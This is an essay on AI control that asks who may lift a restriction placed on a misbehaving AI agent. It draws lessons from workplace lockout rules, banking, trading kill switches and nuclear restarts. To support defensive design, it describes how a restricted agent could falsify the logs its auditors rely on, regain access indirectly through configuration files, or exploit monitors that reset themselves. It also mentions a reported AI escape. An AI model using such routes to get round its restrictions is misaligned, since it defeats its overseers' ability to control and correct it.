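*L3M* (2026), a design for running agents that extend their own software, uses separation of duties, so a party that can write an action may not also authorise it. An attacker who takes over one party therefore cannot do both. An agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself, and when one model proposes a risky action, another model with no tools of its own judges it. Human approval of certain files covers only the exact contents the person read, so any later edit cancels it. A company could likewise void approval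 to lift a restriction if anyone changes the agent before the restart.

Records need similar protection. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a client program could alter both what the system did and the reference against which an auditor would check it. The two then agreed, although neither matched the intended policy. When the reference was held independently, the system could reject the false account, even if the action had already taken effect. An approver who relies on logs that the restricted agent can edit could be approving a request based on the agent's false account of its actions.

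*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends putting authority over backups in a separate administrative domain that the agent cannot reach through ordinary permission requests. It also warns that an agent unable to delete a backup itself may get the same result indirectly. Similarly, a restricted coding agent could restore its own access without touching the approver's account if it can still edit the configuration file from which the company rebuilds permissions each morning.

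If the monitor's account could only cut the coding agent's access, an attacker who took over the monitor could keep the agent offline, which would be a nuisance, but could not put it back online. The attacker could also stop the monitor from imposing restrictions, and a separate approver would not prevent that. Using two accounts also wouldn't help much if one administrator could reset both passwords. Within those limits, the argument is strong because the benefit follows from how the permissions work, without assuming anything about the approver's character.

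### People restrict sooner when someone else handles the return

If the person who stops a system must later prove that it is safe to restart, stopping it commits her to days of extra work, so she may wait for a clearer sign of danger. If someone else has to prove it, she can stop the system on a suspicion and go back to her job.

*Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a design in which agents turn tasks they repeat into fixed scripts. A human must authorise each promotion that gives a script more to do, but returning work from a script to the slower reasoning process requires no authorisation, because it reduces autonomy. Since restricting is the easier step, people may do it sooner, though this is a plausible guess about incentives and not an experimental result.

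The guess could also be wrong in practice. If lifting any restriction takes a committee two weeks, an engineer may hesitate to impose one over a doubtful alarm. People's readiness to impose restrictions probably depends on how quickly they can be lifted, as well as on having a separate approver. Someone who is unaffected by a restriction may also impose too many. A company can discourage this by reviewing restrictions afterwards, as long as it doesn't punish people for every honest false alarm.

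*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint on governing robots after deployment, shows that if a robot's permissions always follow its worst recorded result, with no way to restore them, occasional sensor faults will eventually reduce them to almost nothing. It proposes counting a single bad reading only if it recurs or a check rules out measurement error. It would also let recertification set new limits, provided that the new tests include every confirmed failure that led to the recertification. An approver of AI step-downs could likewise require that the agent first be tested in the situation where it went wrong.

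### Lifting needs evidence that the imposer did not need

Restricting a system on weak evidence can be reasonable when a mistake would be far more expensive than a delay. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *C* the cost of holding it back, and *L* the loss if the danger is real and the system runs freely. Letting it run has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Restricting it wastes *C* if it was harmless, which has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Restricting is the better choice when

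*p* / (1 − *p*) > *C* / *L*.

The left side is the odds of danger. Suppose holding the coding agent back costs $0.1 million and a real leak would cost $50 million. The threshold is then 0.1 / 50 = 0.002, or odds of 1 to 500.

Suppose also that the odds of danger before any alarm are 0.001. Evidence multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the agent is dangerous than if it is safe. Evidence that is twice as likely if the agent is dangerous doubles the odds to 0.002, so anything slightly stronger justifies a restriction. An alarm this weak will usually be false, but the restriction is still worth imposing.

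Suppose instead that the alarm was much stronger and favoured danger by 100 to 1. The odds of danger rise to 0.1, or roughly a 9% chance, so the agent is still probably harmless. But 0.1 is 50 times the threshold, so justifying lifting the restriction takes about 50-to-1 evidence of safety. That is far more evidence than was needed to justify imposing it, even though the threshold is the same for both decisions.

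The gap between restricting and lifting depends on the numbers:

| Case | Odds of danger after the alarm | Threshold odds | Evidence of safety needed to lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.1 | 0.002 | About 50 to 1 |
| Weaker alarm, favouring danger by 4 to 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | About 2 to 1 |
| Holding the agent back costs $1 million | 0.1 | 0.02 | About 5 to 1 |
| Partial lifting that ends the cost of the hold but caps the loss at $5 million | 0.1 | 0.02 | About 5 to 1 |

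Lifting a restriction takes little evidence if the alarm behind it was weak. Lifting it only partly also takes much less evidence, which is a good reason to restore an agent's write access before its network access. The estimated cost of the hold matters just as much. If the product team convinces the approver that the hold will cost $1 million rather than $100,000, the evidence the team must supply falls by a factor of ten. The product team knows that cost best but gains from exaggerating it, so the approver should hear its estimate without automatically adopting it. The estimate should include only future costs, since lifting the restriction won't recover the hours already lost.

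A test that a safe agent always passes provides 50-to-1 evidence only if a dangerous agent would pass it no more than 2% of the time. Two tests that each provide 7-to-1 evidence would together provide 49-to-1 evidence, but only if their blind spots are unrelated. In Weber and Taneja's experiments, a check that compared a script's sequence of actions with a trusted reference could not detect 11 of 13 cases in which the script had taken on work it should have left alone. Changing the check's threshold could not fix this, and running the same check again would have added almost no evidence.

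Inconclusive evidence about a danger does not make the danger less likely. Allan McDonald, an engineer at Thiokol, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the company returned from a half-hour discussion, called the temperature data inconclusive, and therefore recommended a launch. If the earlier warning had been good enough to stop the launch, inconclusive data gave no reason to withdraw it. Thiokol was in effect now asking for proof that the launch was dangerous rather than proof that it was safe.

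None of this strictly requires a different person, since the engineer who imposed the restriction could gather strong evidence of safety herself. But she may have acted within minutes, on one signal, without knowing whether a repair would work. Her authority to restrict on thin evidence doesn't show that she can judge whether a restart is safe. An automated monitor that checks for connections to unlisted servers is even less able to judge that.

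Han and Boyle use this difference in evidence to argue for separating the right to restrict from the right to restore. They write that a narrow emergency stop can be reasonable on evidence too thin to authorise a restart, and that keeping the restriction is then the correct outcome. They also doubt the restricted agents' reports about who holds authority, since an approver would be relying on the systems under suspicion. They offer the separation as "a default for debate", which seems about right. The calculation supports requiring fresh evidence after a strong alarm, but after a weak one the same requirement could do more harm than good.

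### The worker's own lock

US rules for servicing dangerous machinery do the opposite of what Han and Boyle propose. They deliberately have the person who imposed a restriction lift it, at least normally. A worker who must reach into a machine first cuts off its power at the source, then padlocks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a regulation of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (29 CFR 1910.147), normally requires the employee who applied the lock to remove it.

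When OSHA (1989) issued the regulation, it explained that anyone who sees a lock on a machine should assume the lock's owner is working there and would be in danger if the power returned. The owner therefore needs complete control over the lock and assurance that nobody else will remove it except in an emergency. Several commenters on the draft thought any exception would be unsafe, while others wanted more flexibility for employers.

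The rule works because the worker is the person at risk and knows when the danger to her has passed. It passes when she has finished and moved away from the machine, which she can tell without a statistical test. She may be in a hurry, but a manager who presses her to remove the lock early is asking her to risk injury.

The coding agent's case differs on both points. If the agent leaks code, the company and its customers bear the loss, while the engineer who cut the agent's access may lose nothing. She also can't tell whether the danger has passed, because the agent may behave well for hours and then try again. The conditions that make the lockout rule safe are missing here, so the rule doesn't justify giving her sole control.

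Even in lockout, removing a lock may not be enough to restart the machine. When a crew works together, each member puts a personal lock on a shared box or similar device. Every lock must come off, and OSHA expects the person in charge to make a final check before the power returns. A single worker can therefore prevent a restart but not order one. OSHA (2006) applied this rule strictly to a power plant that kept the keys to its equipment locks in such a box. A supervisor who needed to test a device was not allowed to use bolt cutters or a master key to get around the workers' personal locks.

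OSHA allows someone else to remove a lock when its owner is unavailable. The employer must check that the owner has left the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact her, and ensure that she knows about the removal before she resumes work. It must also show that its procedure is as safe as having her remove the lock. OSHA (2000) accepted the use of a master key if the employer strictly controls who can use it, and withdrew earlier guidance requiring that the lock be destroyed. OSHA does not accept convenience as a reason, so an owner who is elsewhere in the building must still remove the lock herself.

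The regulation separates some duties too. Someone other than the people using a lockout procedure must inspect it at least once a year. In shipyards, a coordinator must log the names of the employees who applied and removed each lock, according to the rule's text on FindLaw. An inspector can then see when the two names differ and ask why.

OSHA credited its lockout-tagout standard with cutting deaths from unexpected machine starts in the car and steel industries by 20% to 55% since 1989, according to ISHN's *Lockout-tagout rule a success, declares OSHA*. That figure covers the whole standard, including training, equipment and inspections, so it doesn't isolate the removal rule's contribution. OSHA also found that many employers still did not comply. The reasoning behind the removal rule supports it better than the death figures do.

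### Should the imposer be heard, or have a veto?

The lockout rule suggests a compromise for AI systems, in which the imposer helps decide whether to lift a restriction but can't decide alone. At a minimum, the approver should hear from the imposer directly. The engineer who cut the coding agent's access may remember that the agent tried three addresses before the alarm, or that a similar alarm last month turned out to be real. If a monitor cut the access, the approver can read its original alert and ask the people who maintain it how often such alerts are false.

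Hearing from the imposer would have mattered in the Challenger case. The officials who approved the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it in writing, or that its engineers still objected after management changed position. NASA project manager Stanley Reinartz testified that he had decided not to raise the matter with the next level of management. The commission concluded that the officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. People who want to restart may not pass on an objection, so the imposer needs a way to reach the approver directly.

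Giving the imposer a veto is stronger, because the approver can't lift the restriction without the imposer's consent. This protects against an approver who is careless or too close to the product team. But it brings back two of the original problems. The product team again knows whom to pressure, and an imposer who is defending an earlier decision can block the return of a harmless system indefinitely. Someone who steals the imposer's account could also use the veto to keep the system offline, though that is usually less harmful than being able to restore it.

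A veto over lifting a restriction makes most sense when the person who imposed it is exposed to the danger, like the worker inside the machine, or represents people who are. If the coding agent can reach customer data, for example, the company could give a veto to the security staff responsible for protecting those customers. An engineer who just happened to be on duty when the alarm went off usually needs only a right to be heard.

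The company could adapt OSHA's exception to keep a veto from becoming permanent. A named senior person could override the veto after trying to reach the imposer, answering any objections in writing, and telling her before the system returns to use. A brief absence, such as a lunch break, would not justify an override. This would preserve most of the protection without letting one person's absence or stubbornness keep the restriction in place.

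### Triggers that reset themselves

An automated monitor that cuts an agent's access and restores it when the alarm clears both imposes the restriction and approves lifting it. This is risky even though no person is reviewing their own decision, because a faulty monitor can lift a restriction it imposed as easily as a compromised employee can.

The alarm may also clear because of the restriction. Suppose a monitor watches for connections from the coding agent to unlisted servers. Once it cuts the agent's network access, it will detect no connections whether the agent is safe or dangerous. The absence of alerts is therefore not evidence either way, and the odds of danger stay at 0.1 in the example above. If the monitor restores access after a quiet hour, the agent can try again.

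*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a single control system that both reduces and restores an agent's authority as the evidence changes. During a severe market disruption, a trading agent might lose the right to trade on its own and be limited to smaller positions, trades approved by a human, or recommendations only. New or restored evidence could later justify giving authority back, up to a ceiling set by the person or organisation in charge. The system also rejects actions approved before the agent's authority changed, so a queued trade can't go ahead under an old approval.

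Restoring an agent's authority automatically is reasonable when the danger comes from an outside condition that the system can measure independently, such as market volatility. It is much less reasonable when the agent itself is under suspicion, because the agent may influence the evidence. Shajari's design lets an operator require human approval in those cases. Shajari tested the reduction and recovery of authority with a simulated broker, which shows that the mechanism can work in one setting but not that it would withstand an agent trying to regain its authority.

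Separating detection from decision partly solves this problem. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting the state of agents, describes a sequence in which a monitor may only mark an agent as under review. A separate coordinator compares alerts from several monitors and decides whether to quarantine the agent or return it to normal, so one faulty monitor can't both flag an agent and decide what happens to it. But the original problem remains if the coordinator can both impose a quarantine and end it alone.

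Other automated processes can lift a restriction without recognising it as one. In Han and Boyle's delivery network, a supervisor cuts a communication link to stop vehicles from entering a closed region. A repair agent detects only a broken link and builds a replacement, and the deliveries start again. Han and Boyle would require approval from the current authority and a check that the repair keeps the risk below the agreed ceiling. In an ordinary company, a script that resets every account to its default permissions overnight could lift a restriction in the same way.

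A human approver helps only if that person examines the evidence. Weber and Taneja would track how long reviewers take, how often they open the evidence and how often they refuse. If a reviewer approves requests in seconds, never opens the evidence and rejects nothing for three months, their system stops admitting new scripts for that type of task without supervision. A person who approves every request automatically is not much better than a timer, so a company could apply the same test to whoever restores its coding agent.

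## How does finance separate restricting from lifting?

Financial rules seldom bar the person who imposed a restriction from lifting it, and more often bar people who would profit from lifting it. A loan officer may downgrade her own customer's loan on a suspicion, but someone with no stake in the lending normally has to agree before the bank treats the loan as sound again. For the coding agent, the product team that wants it back would be a greater concern than the engineer who cut its access at 02:00.

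Barings, a London merchant bank, failed in February 1995 after neglecting this principle in its Singapore office. Nick Leeson ran both the futures trading there and the back office, which settled and recorded the trades. He hid his losses in error account 88888, reported profits to London, and eventually lost more than £800 million. A 1994 internal audit warned that he held too much power and recommended that he give up the back office, but he still controlled it when the bank collapsed.

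Leeson could falsify the records, but he had to keep asking London for funds because the Singapore exchange demanded deposits as his positions lost money. His managers could have followed up those requests. An AI system that misbehaves inside its developer's network usually doesn't generate any requests for payment. If the team that runs the system also keeps its logs, there may be no second record to check them against.

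### Loan ratings fall easily and rise slowly

A bank rates each loan for the risk that the borrower will not repay, and a poor rating works much like a restriction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, advises in its examiners' handbook *Rating Credit Risk* (2001) that riskier loans need closer supervision and more frequent review, and that the rating should also influence who may approve the credit and how much the bank lends. Raising a loan's rating can therefore ease several restrictions at once.

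The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has rules for banks that use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold. Under these rules, a party that does not directly stand to benefit from the loan must complete or approve each rating of a company, government or other bank, and each periodic review. A lending officer can still draft the rating if someone independent approves it.

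This rule applies equally to upgrades and downgrades. It separates the people who approve ratings from those who profit from the loans, but it allows the same person to impose a restriction and later lift it. For example, an independent analyst could downgrade a loan in March and restore its rating in September.

Downgrading a loan requires different evidence from upgrading it. The OCC gives the example of a business in the third year of a seven-year loan that has made every payment on time. Its prospects are weakening, and its expected cash flow over the coming year will not cover what it owes. The bank should downgrade the loan before the borrower misses a payment. For an upgrade, examiners normally wait until the borrower has corrected its weaknesses and then performed well for a sustained period, and a plan for improvement is not enough. The OCC handbook's passage on upgrades mentions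 no separate or more senior approver, so the extra caution comes from the evidence and the waiting time.

The US Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Credit Risk Review Systems*, issued in 2020, comes closer to a rule about who may lift a restriction. Under the guidance, when a loan officer and an independent reviewer rate a loan differently, the lower rating typically prevails, so the lending side can lower a rating without the reviewer's agreement. If the reviewer's rating is the lower one, the officer can produce more information, but the rating rises only when the reviewer or an independent arbiter agrees.

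This is close to what Han and Boyle propose for AI, but it adds an arbiter who can overrule the reviewer, which prevents a stubborn reviewer from holding back a good loan indefinitely. The guidance describes typical practice and leaves banks some freedom, so it shows what regulators consider sound, but it doesn't show that the method reduces losses. Researchers have separately studied how such checks affect loan officers.

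Banks still rely mainly on their lending staff to notice trouble, because those staff talk to the borrowers. The guidance encourages this but warns against relying on them too heavily. One reason, according to the OCC, is that a lender may hide a customer's problems to avoid handing the customer over to a specialist team for bad loans. A product team could likewise keep quiet about its agent's odd behaviour to avoid losing the agent to the security department.

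The guidance deals with the reviewer's incentives more than the lender's. An independent reviewer has no control over the loan, takes no part in approving it, and is not influenced by those who do. In a small bank, a loan officer may review a colleague's loans if her pay does not depend on the ratings. The guidance also describes it as prudent for the review function to report directly to the board or one of its committees. A small AI company could adapt the small-bank arrangement by having an engineer from an unrelated project approve the agent's return. This would take little effort, but an engineer who expects a favour back is only partly independent.

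### What counts as good performance

An upgrade requires sustained performance "under reasonable repayment terms". The terms matter because a borrower given a year's holiday from repayments will miss none that year, which is very little evidence that it can pay. The OCC warns examiners that lenders can mask poor performance with extensions, deferrals and renewals.

A week without incident is equally weak evidence about the coding agent if it had no network access. To earn an upgrade, it would have to behave well when it could misbehave, for example in a test environment where an outside server appears reachable but isn't. Even then, the comparison with lending is imperfect. A borrower that makes its payments has paid, whatever its motives, whereas a model might recognise the test and behave well only while it lasts.

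Banks also check how their exceptions turn out. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank that lets people override a model's rating must identify who may approve overrides and track how the overridden ratings perform. It also keeps a history of each borrower's ratings, including the person or model responsible. The OCC suggests that a bank's reports show the ratio of upgrades to downgrades, and rating changes broken down by loan officer. A reviewer can then see whether one officer's customers are upgraded much more often than other officers' customers.

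An AI company could easily keep the same records, noting each restriction lifted against a monitor's advice, who approved the lifting, and whether the agent set off another alarm. Learning from the records would be harder. If a bank overrides the ratings on 500 loans and assumes that 2% of them will default, it expects about 10 defaults. If it sees 25, the overrides are probably too generous, unless a recession has hit all the borrowers at once. An AI company that lifts five restrictions a year, each with a 2% chance of a serious incident, expects one incident every ten years, so it will have replaced both its approvers and its models before it has enough cases to judge the approvers.

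### Lending limits rise with rank

Banks also limit how much each person may approve. The OCC's June 2026 lending handbook describes "laddered" authority, in which larger or riskier loans need approval from higher up. The handbook replaced a 1998 booklet, according to the OCC bulletin announcing it, *Credit Risk* (2026).

In a bank with such a ladder, a junior officer might approve loans of up to $250,000 alone, a senior officer up to $2 million, and a credit committee anything larger. A poor risk rating, a borrower's troubled history or an exception to the bank's policy can also move a loan up the ladder. The board generally reviews and approves any commercial loan big enough to damage the bank's finances if the borrower defaults.

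The same system of authority covers changes to a loan's terms and exceptions to policy, which are the closest equivalent to lifting a restriction. Suppose a borrower has promised to keep its debts below a certain level and now asks the bank to waive that condition. The bank would lend no new money but would take on more risk, so someone with enough authority has to agree. An AI company could likewise treat restoring an agent's network access as a new decision, even if it approved the agent with that access months ago.

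The OCC recommends no single form of loan approval. One person with authority can act quickly and is clearly accountable, but can do a lot of harm if her judgement or honesty is poor. A committee pools its members' knowledge, but it moves more slowly and can leave nobody feeling responsible. Either form may be more objective if it involves a senior credit officer or team whose main goal is loan quality.

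In this system, separation of duties applies even to senior staff. The people who pay out loans and make the accounting entries typically don't report to managers in the lending department. Examiners also check whether loan officers can put informal pressure on them. If a small bank has too few staff to separate the jobs fully, examiners look for other controls, such as checks that detect problems afterwards.

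Ladders suit lending because banks can put a rough price on a mistake. The standard calculation multiplies three estimates:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount owed.

A $1 million loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss on default has an expected loss of $8,000 (0.02 × 0.4 × $1 million). If the borrower's finances weaken and the chance of default rises to 10%, the expected loss becomes $40,000, although the loan is no bigger. This is a good reason to base the ladder on the risk rating as well as the amount.

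The amount lent also roughly caps what the bank can lose on that loan. A request to restore an AI agent's network access includes no such figure. The damage could range from nothing to the company's entire codebase and its customers' data, and there is no history of thousands of similar agents from which to estimate the odds. An AI company that wanted its own approval ladder would first have to choose a substitute for the dollar amount.

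### Who may switch trading back on

Trading firms face a problem more like the coding agent's. A faulty program can send thousands of orders before anyone notices, so firms need a kill switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which supplements the EU's MiFID II law on financial markets, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must know which program and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must always be able to reach the people who hold the kill switch.

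The article on the kill switch does not cover the restart. Other articles may apply if the firm has repaired the program. A person designated by senior management must authorise a substantial update before the firm deploys it and review any material change to the live system. The firm must also record who made a change and who approved it. But if a trader concludes that the alarm was false and switches the same program back on, there is no update to authorise or review. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar gap, since restoring an agent's old permissions may not count as a new deployment.

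The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms, expects them to have both manual and automated controls that can stop algorithmic trading (PRA, 2018). Restarting always takes manual intervention. The firm's written procedure must clearly identify who has authority to restart trading and set out the factors to consider in that decision. The PRA also expects firms to test the stopping controls periodically, including how fast they work.

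The manual restart rules out triggers that reset themselves, and it is a cheap rule to copy. So is naming the person in advance.

The PRA does not require the person who restarts trading to come from outside the trading desk, or to differ from whoever stopped it, so a firm could presumably name the head of the desk. The regulator is stricter about approving a new or amended program. The trading desk, the independent risk managers and other control functions must all sign off, and a team that did not write the code must test it. Risk managers can also restrict trading or impose extra limits. It's a little odd to require independent people for the first launch but not for a restart after something has gone wrong, when there is more reason for doubt.

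The PRA warns firms not to break a significant change into several small ones so that each gets lighter testing. Restoring an AI agent's permissions in steps is usually wise, but it creates a similar way to avoid scrutiny. For example, a product team might ask for write access on Monday, one package site on Tuesday and ten more sites on Thursday. Each request looks minor compared with the one before, but by Friday the agent has all the permissions it had before the alarm, and nobody has considered whether it should. An approver can guard against this by comparing each request with the permissions the agent had just after they were cut, as well as with those it had the day before.

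The European Commission's rules also require a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading program. These limits cover the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of markets it uses. The regulation's preamble calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring even for programs that have already worked well on another market. The same caution should apply when a system is restarted after an alarm.

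### A firm that would bear the loss

Parties other than the trading firm can also have its trading stopped. The handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a trading venue to be able to suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at the request of the member, a clearing member, the regulator or, where its rules allow, the central clearing house. A clearing member is a firm that guarantees other firms' trades and has to pay if they cannot.

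Exchanges give clearing firms different roles in a trading firm's re-entry. On Nasdaq's options markets, a firm that has used the kill switch must contact the exchange, whose staff then let it send orders again. The clearing firm can ask to be notified of the re-entry. Under New York Stock Exchange Rule 7.19, when an automatic risk control has blocked a firm's orders, the exchange needs the firm's consent to reinstate it and, under some arrangements, the clearing firm's consent too.

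The clearing firm is well placed to approve a return to trading because its own money is at stake. It earns modest fees if trading resumes but could face a very large bill if the program is still faulty. This gives it reason to be cautious, but not to block trading for ever, since it would then earn nothing. Relying on these incentives is better than asking a disinterested official to be careful.

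AI companies usually have nobody in this position. The customers whose data the coding agent can reach would bear part of the loss, but they probably don't know that anyone has restricted the agent, let alone that somebody wants to lift the restriction. A company could give a large customer, an insurer or the owner of a connected system a contractual right to refuse. That might work for an agent with access to one client's records, but it is harder to see who would hold that right for a training run that could harm people with no connection to the developer.

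Trading firms can also recover from many mistakes. A kill switch cancels only unfilled orders, so the firm still holds whatever the faulty program bought. It can normally sell those holdings, perhaps at a large loss, but it has no similar way to undo a leak of its code. A procedure that lets trading resume within minutes may therefore be reasonable for a trading program but too quick for an agent with access to secrets.

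### How JPMorgan got back under its limit

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In 2012, it lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man who took the positions the "London Whale" because the positions were so large. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the events in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

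One of the bank's limits was based on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day. At the 95% level that JPMorgan used, losses should exceed the estimate on about one day in twenty. In January 2012, the office's growing positions pushed the whole bank over its $125 million VaR limit for several days. The chief executive and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million, which was set to expire on 31 January.

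Just before the relief expired, a new VaR model took effect for the office. The office had developed the model and pressed for its approval, arguing that the old one overstated the risk. The office's measured VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and left it well below the limit. Its traders had not halved their positions, and they added to them over the following weeks.

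A risk limit caps the bank's measure of the risk in its traders' holdings. After a breach, the traders can reduce their holdings, someone can raise the limit, or someone can change how the bank measures risk. If the new measure gives half the old figure for the same holdings, the traders can take about twice as much risk as before without breaching the limit. Doubling the limit would have the same effect, but an executive would have had to approve it, and the increase would have looked alarming.

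The bank's model reviewers approved the new model, but their job was to decide whether it measured risk acceptably, not whether the office should take more risk. The model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and JPMorgan's own investigation later found a calculation error that made the risk look smaller. In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised the reported figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

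The office also breached limits other than VaR. The Subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and found that managers often ignored the breaches or raised the limits. The case shows that an organisation can remove a restriction without anybody deciding to. It doesn't prove that the change of VaR model caused the losses, because even a perfect model might not have stopped them.

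This lesson applies to AI almost unchanged. If the product team can edit the coding agent's list of permitted servers, it can add the server that set off the alarm, and using that server will no longer count as a violation. The same problem arises if a monitor scores each action's suspiciousness from 0 to 1 and cuts access at 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would clearly loosen the restriction. Retraining the monitor so that an action that used to trigger the cutoff scores only 0.7 has a similar effect, but may be recorded as a routine improvement.

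Sometimes the measure behind a restriction is wrong, as when a monitor raises an alarm at every harmless download. Such a monitor should be changed, and a ban on changes during a restriction would keep it in use. A better rule is to treat any change that would end a current restriction as a request to lift it, with the same approver and the same evidence required. The company could also run the old and new measures side by side for a while and investigate where their results differ before relying on the looser one.

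Bank regulators already partly address who may change models and risk controls. For loan ratings, the Basel Committee gives a unit independent of the lending staff ultimate responsibility for changes to rating models and requires it to document the reasons. For trading programs, the PRA expects an inventory of risk controls that shows each control's current setting, who may change it, and any other values it can take without further authorisation. At JPMorgan, though, people outside the trading desk did review the model. Independence helps less if reviewers judge a model on its technical merits and do not have to consider which limit it would loosen.

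JPMorgan had outside checks on its model that an AI company may lack. Its positions had market prices, and the firms on the other side of the trades could dispute its valuations and demand collateral. Within months, losses showed that the model was wrong. After someone loosens an AI monitor, the only visible result may be fewer alarms, which looks like success.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

In February 2018, the Fed, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank's staff had opened accounts that customers had not asked for, among other abuses. Wells Fargo could still lend and take deposits within that limit.

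The Fed set the conditions for lifting the cap in the order that imposed it. Wells Fargo had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get the Fed's approval for them, carry them out, and have an outside party review the results. The Fed later confirmed that its Board of Governors would vote on the decision rather than leave it to staff. The Board lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it. Other parts of the order remained in force, and it called for a second outside review after the cap was lifted, to see whether the improvements would last.

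The Fed both imposed the cap and lifted it. That was less worrying than it would be inside a company, because the Fed did not profit from Wells Fargo's growth and the bank had no vote. The governors could still have been too proud to admit that the cap had gone on too long, or too keen to declare success. Turnover reduced that problem, because Jerome Powell was the only governor from February 2018 still on the Board in 2025, and the others had no decision of their own to defend. An AI company that wants its restrictions to last days or weeks can't count on turnover and would have to choose an approver who had not imposed the restriction.

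The Fed also eased the cap once, in April 2020, so that Wells Fargo could make more loans to small businesses under pandemic relief programmes. It required the bank to pass on the benefits of that lending to the US Treasury or to approved non-profit groups, so the change met an urgent need without rewarding the bank. Similarly, a company that needs its coding agent back for one critical security repair could grant access for that job alone and not count the work towards the product team's targets. The team would then have less reason to claim further emergencies.

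For AI developers, the most useful part of the Wells Fargo case is probably that the Fed wrote the exit conditions at the start. Doing so prevents a later argument over what the restriction was for and lets the restricted team know what to work on. But the Fed knew what had gone wrong at Wells Fargo before it wrote the order, whereas at 02:10 nobody knows why the agent tried to reach the server. The engineer on duty could still record who may lift the restriction and what that person must find out first, and leave the technical conditions until the investigation has found the cause.

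When a developer pauses its own model, no outside body like the Fed has a say in the decision unless a law or contract gives it one. A developer might also replace a restricted model within months, whereas Wells Fargo was still much the same business after seven years. If the restriction applied only to that model, the replacement could have full permissions and the same fault. The Fed capped the assets of the whole company, so Wells Fargo could not get round the order by growing under a different product name. Similarly, an AI developer could attach its restriction to the agent's role and tools, so that any successor would inherit it until the approver agrees to lift it.

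## How does nuclear safety decide who may authorise a restart?

In the United States, the staff of a commercial nuclear plant may restart the reactor themselves after most unplanned shutdowns. If they cannot explain the shutdown, a review committee must assess it first, and if the reactor exceeded a safety limit, only the regulator can authorise the restart. Who may authorise a restart therefore depends on what went wrong and how well the staff understand it, whereas under financial rules authority depends mostly on who would profit from lifting a restriction.

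In February 1983, staff at the Salem plant in New Jersey restarted a reactor without realising that its automatic shutdown system had failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, tightened the first two steps afterwards.

### Salem restarts with a broken shutdown system

A reactor trip is a rapid shutdown, either automatic or by an operator. At Salem Unit 1, the automatic trip depended on two circuit breakers, either of which could stop the reactor by opening. On 22 February, with the reactor at 20% power during a routine startup, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a trip signal. Neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The staff investigated why the operator had stepped in but did not discover that the automatic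 trip had failed, and they restarted the plant.

On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again. This time about 30 seconds passed between the automatic signal and the manual trip, according to NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*. In *Salem Restart Status Report*, Dircks (1983) told the commissioners that an NRC team arrived on 26 February and that its questions led the plant's owner to look more closely at the computer printout from the 22nd, which had recorded the first failure.

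The manual trip had hidden the problem because each breaker had two devices that could open it. The automatic signal reached only one, which had stuck, while the operator's switch also used the other. A successful manual trip was therefore no evidence that the automatic trip worked.

If a reactor fails to trip when it should, the cooling system may rupture and the core may melt, according to the NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant*. The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine until then, for starting the plant with its trip equipment broken, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

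Someone reviewing the coding agent's restart could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the monitor detects the agent's attempt to reach the outside server but fails to cut the agent's access, and an engineer cuts it by hand a minute later. If the approver asks only why the agent tried to reach the server, the company may restore the agent's access with a monitor that can't stop it next time. Forkast's report that an automatic shutdown failed during OpenAI's September escape suggests the risk is real. An approver should check whether the restriction took effect as designed.

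Salem had warnings before Unit 1's breakers failed. One of Unit 2's breakers failed on 6 January, and technicians then cleaned and lubricated the breakers on Unit 1 as well. The work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality-assurance review. Both Unit 1 breakers worked on 20 February but failed two days later.

### The evidence for Salem's second restart

After the second failure, the final decision on whether to allow the restart passed from the plant's staff to the NRC's commissioners. Dircks, the agency's senior staff official, had sent them a list of problems, divided into those the owner had to solve before startup and those that could wait.

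The owner fitted new trip devices to all four of Unit 1's breakers. The manufacturer tested each device 25 times before installation, and each was tested ten more times on its breaker. A device that failed 8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 35 tests, if the tests were independent (0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The NRC could accept so few tests because its investigators had also attributed the failures to wear, dirt and poor lubrication, which were unlikely to affect a new device. They could also measure the remaining risk. The manufacturer said that opening a breaker should take no more than 31 ounces of force, but one of Unit 1's breakers needed 38. The owner agreed to confirm before startup that 31 ounces was enough.

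Management problems were harder to settle than equipment problems, because showing that managers will read the next printout properly takes much longer than measuring the force on a latch, which an engineer can do in an afternoon. Dircks reported in late March that there had been less apparent progress on the management problems, although he considered them more important.

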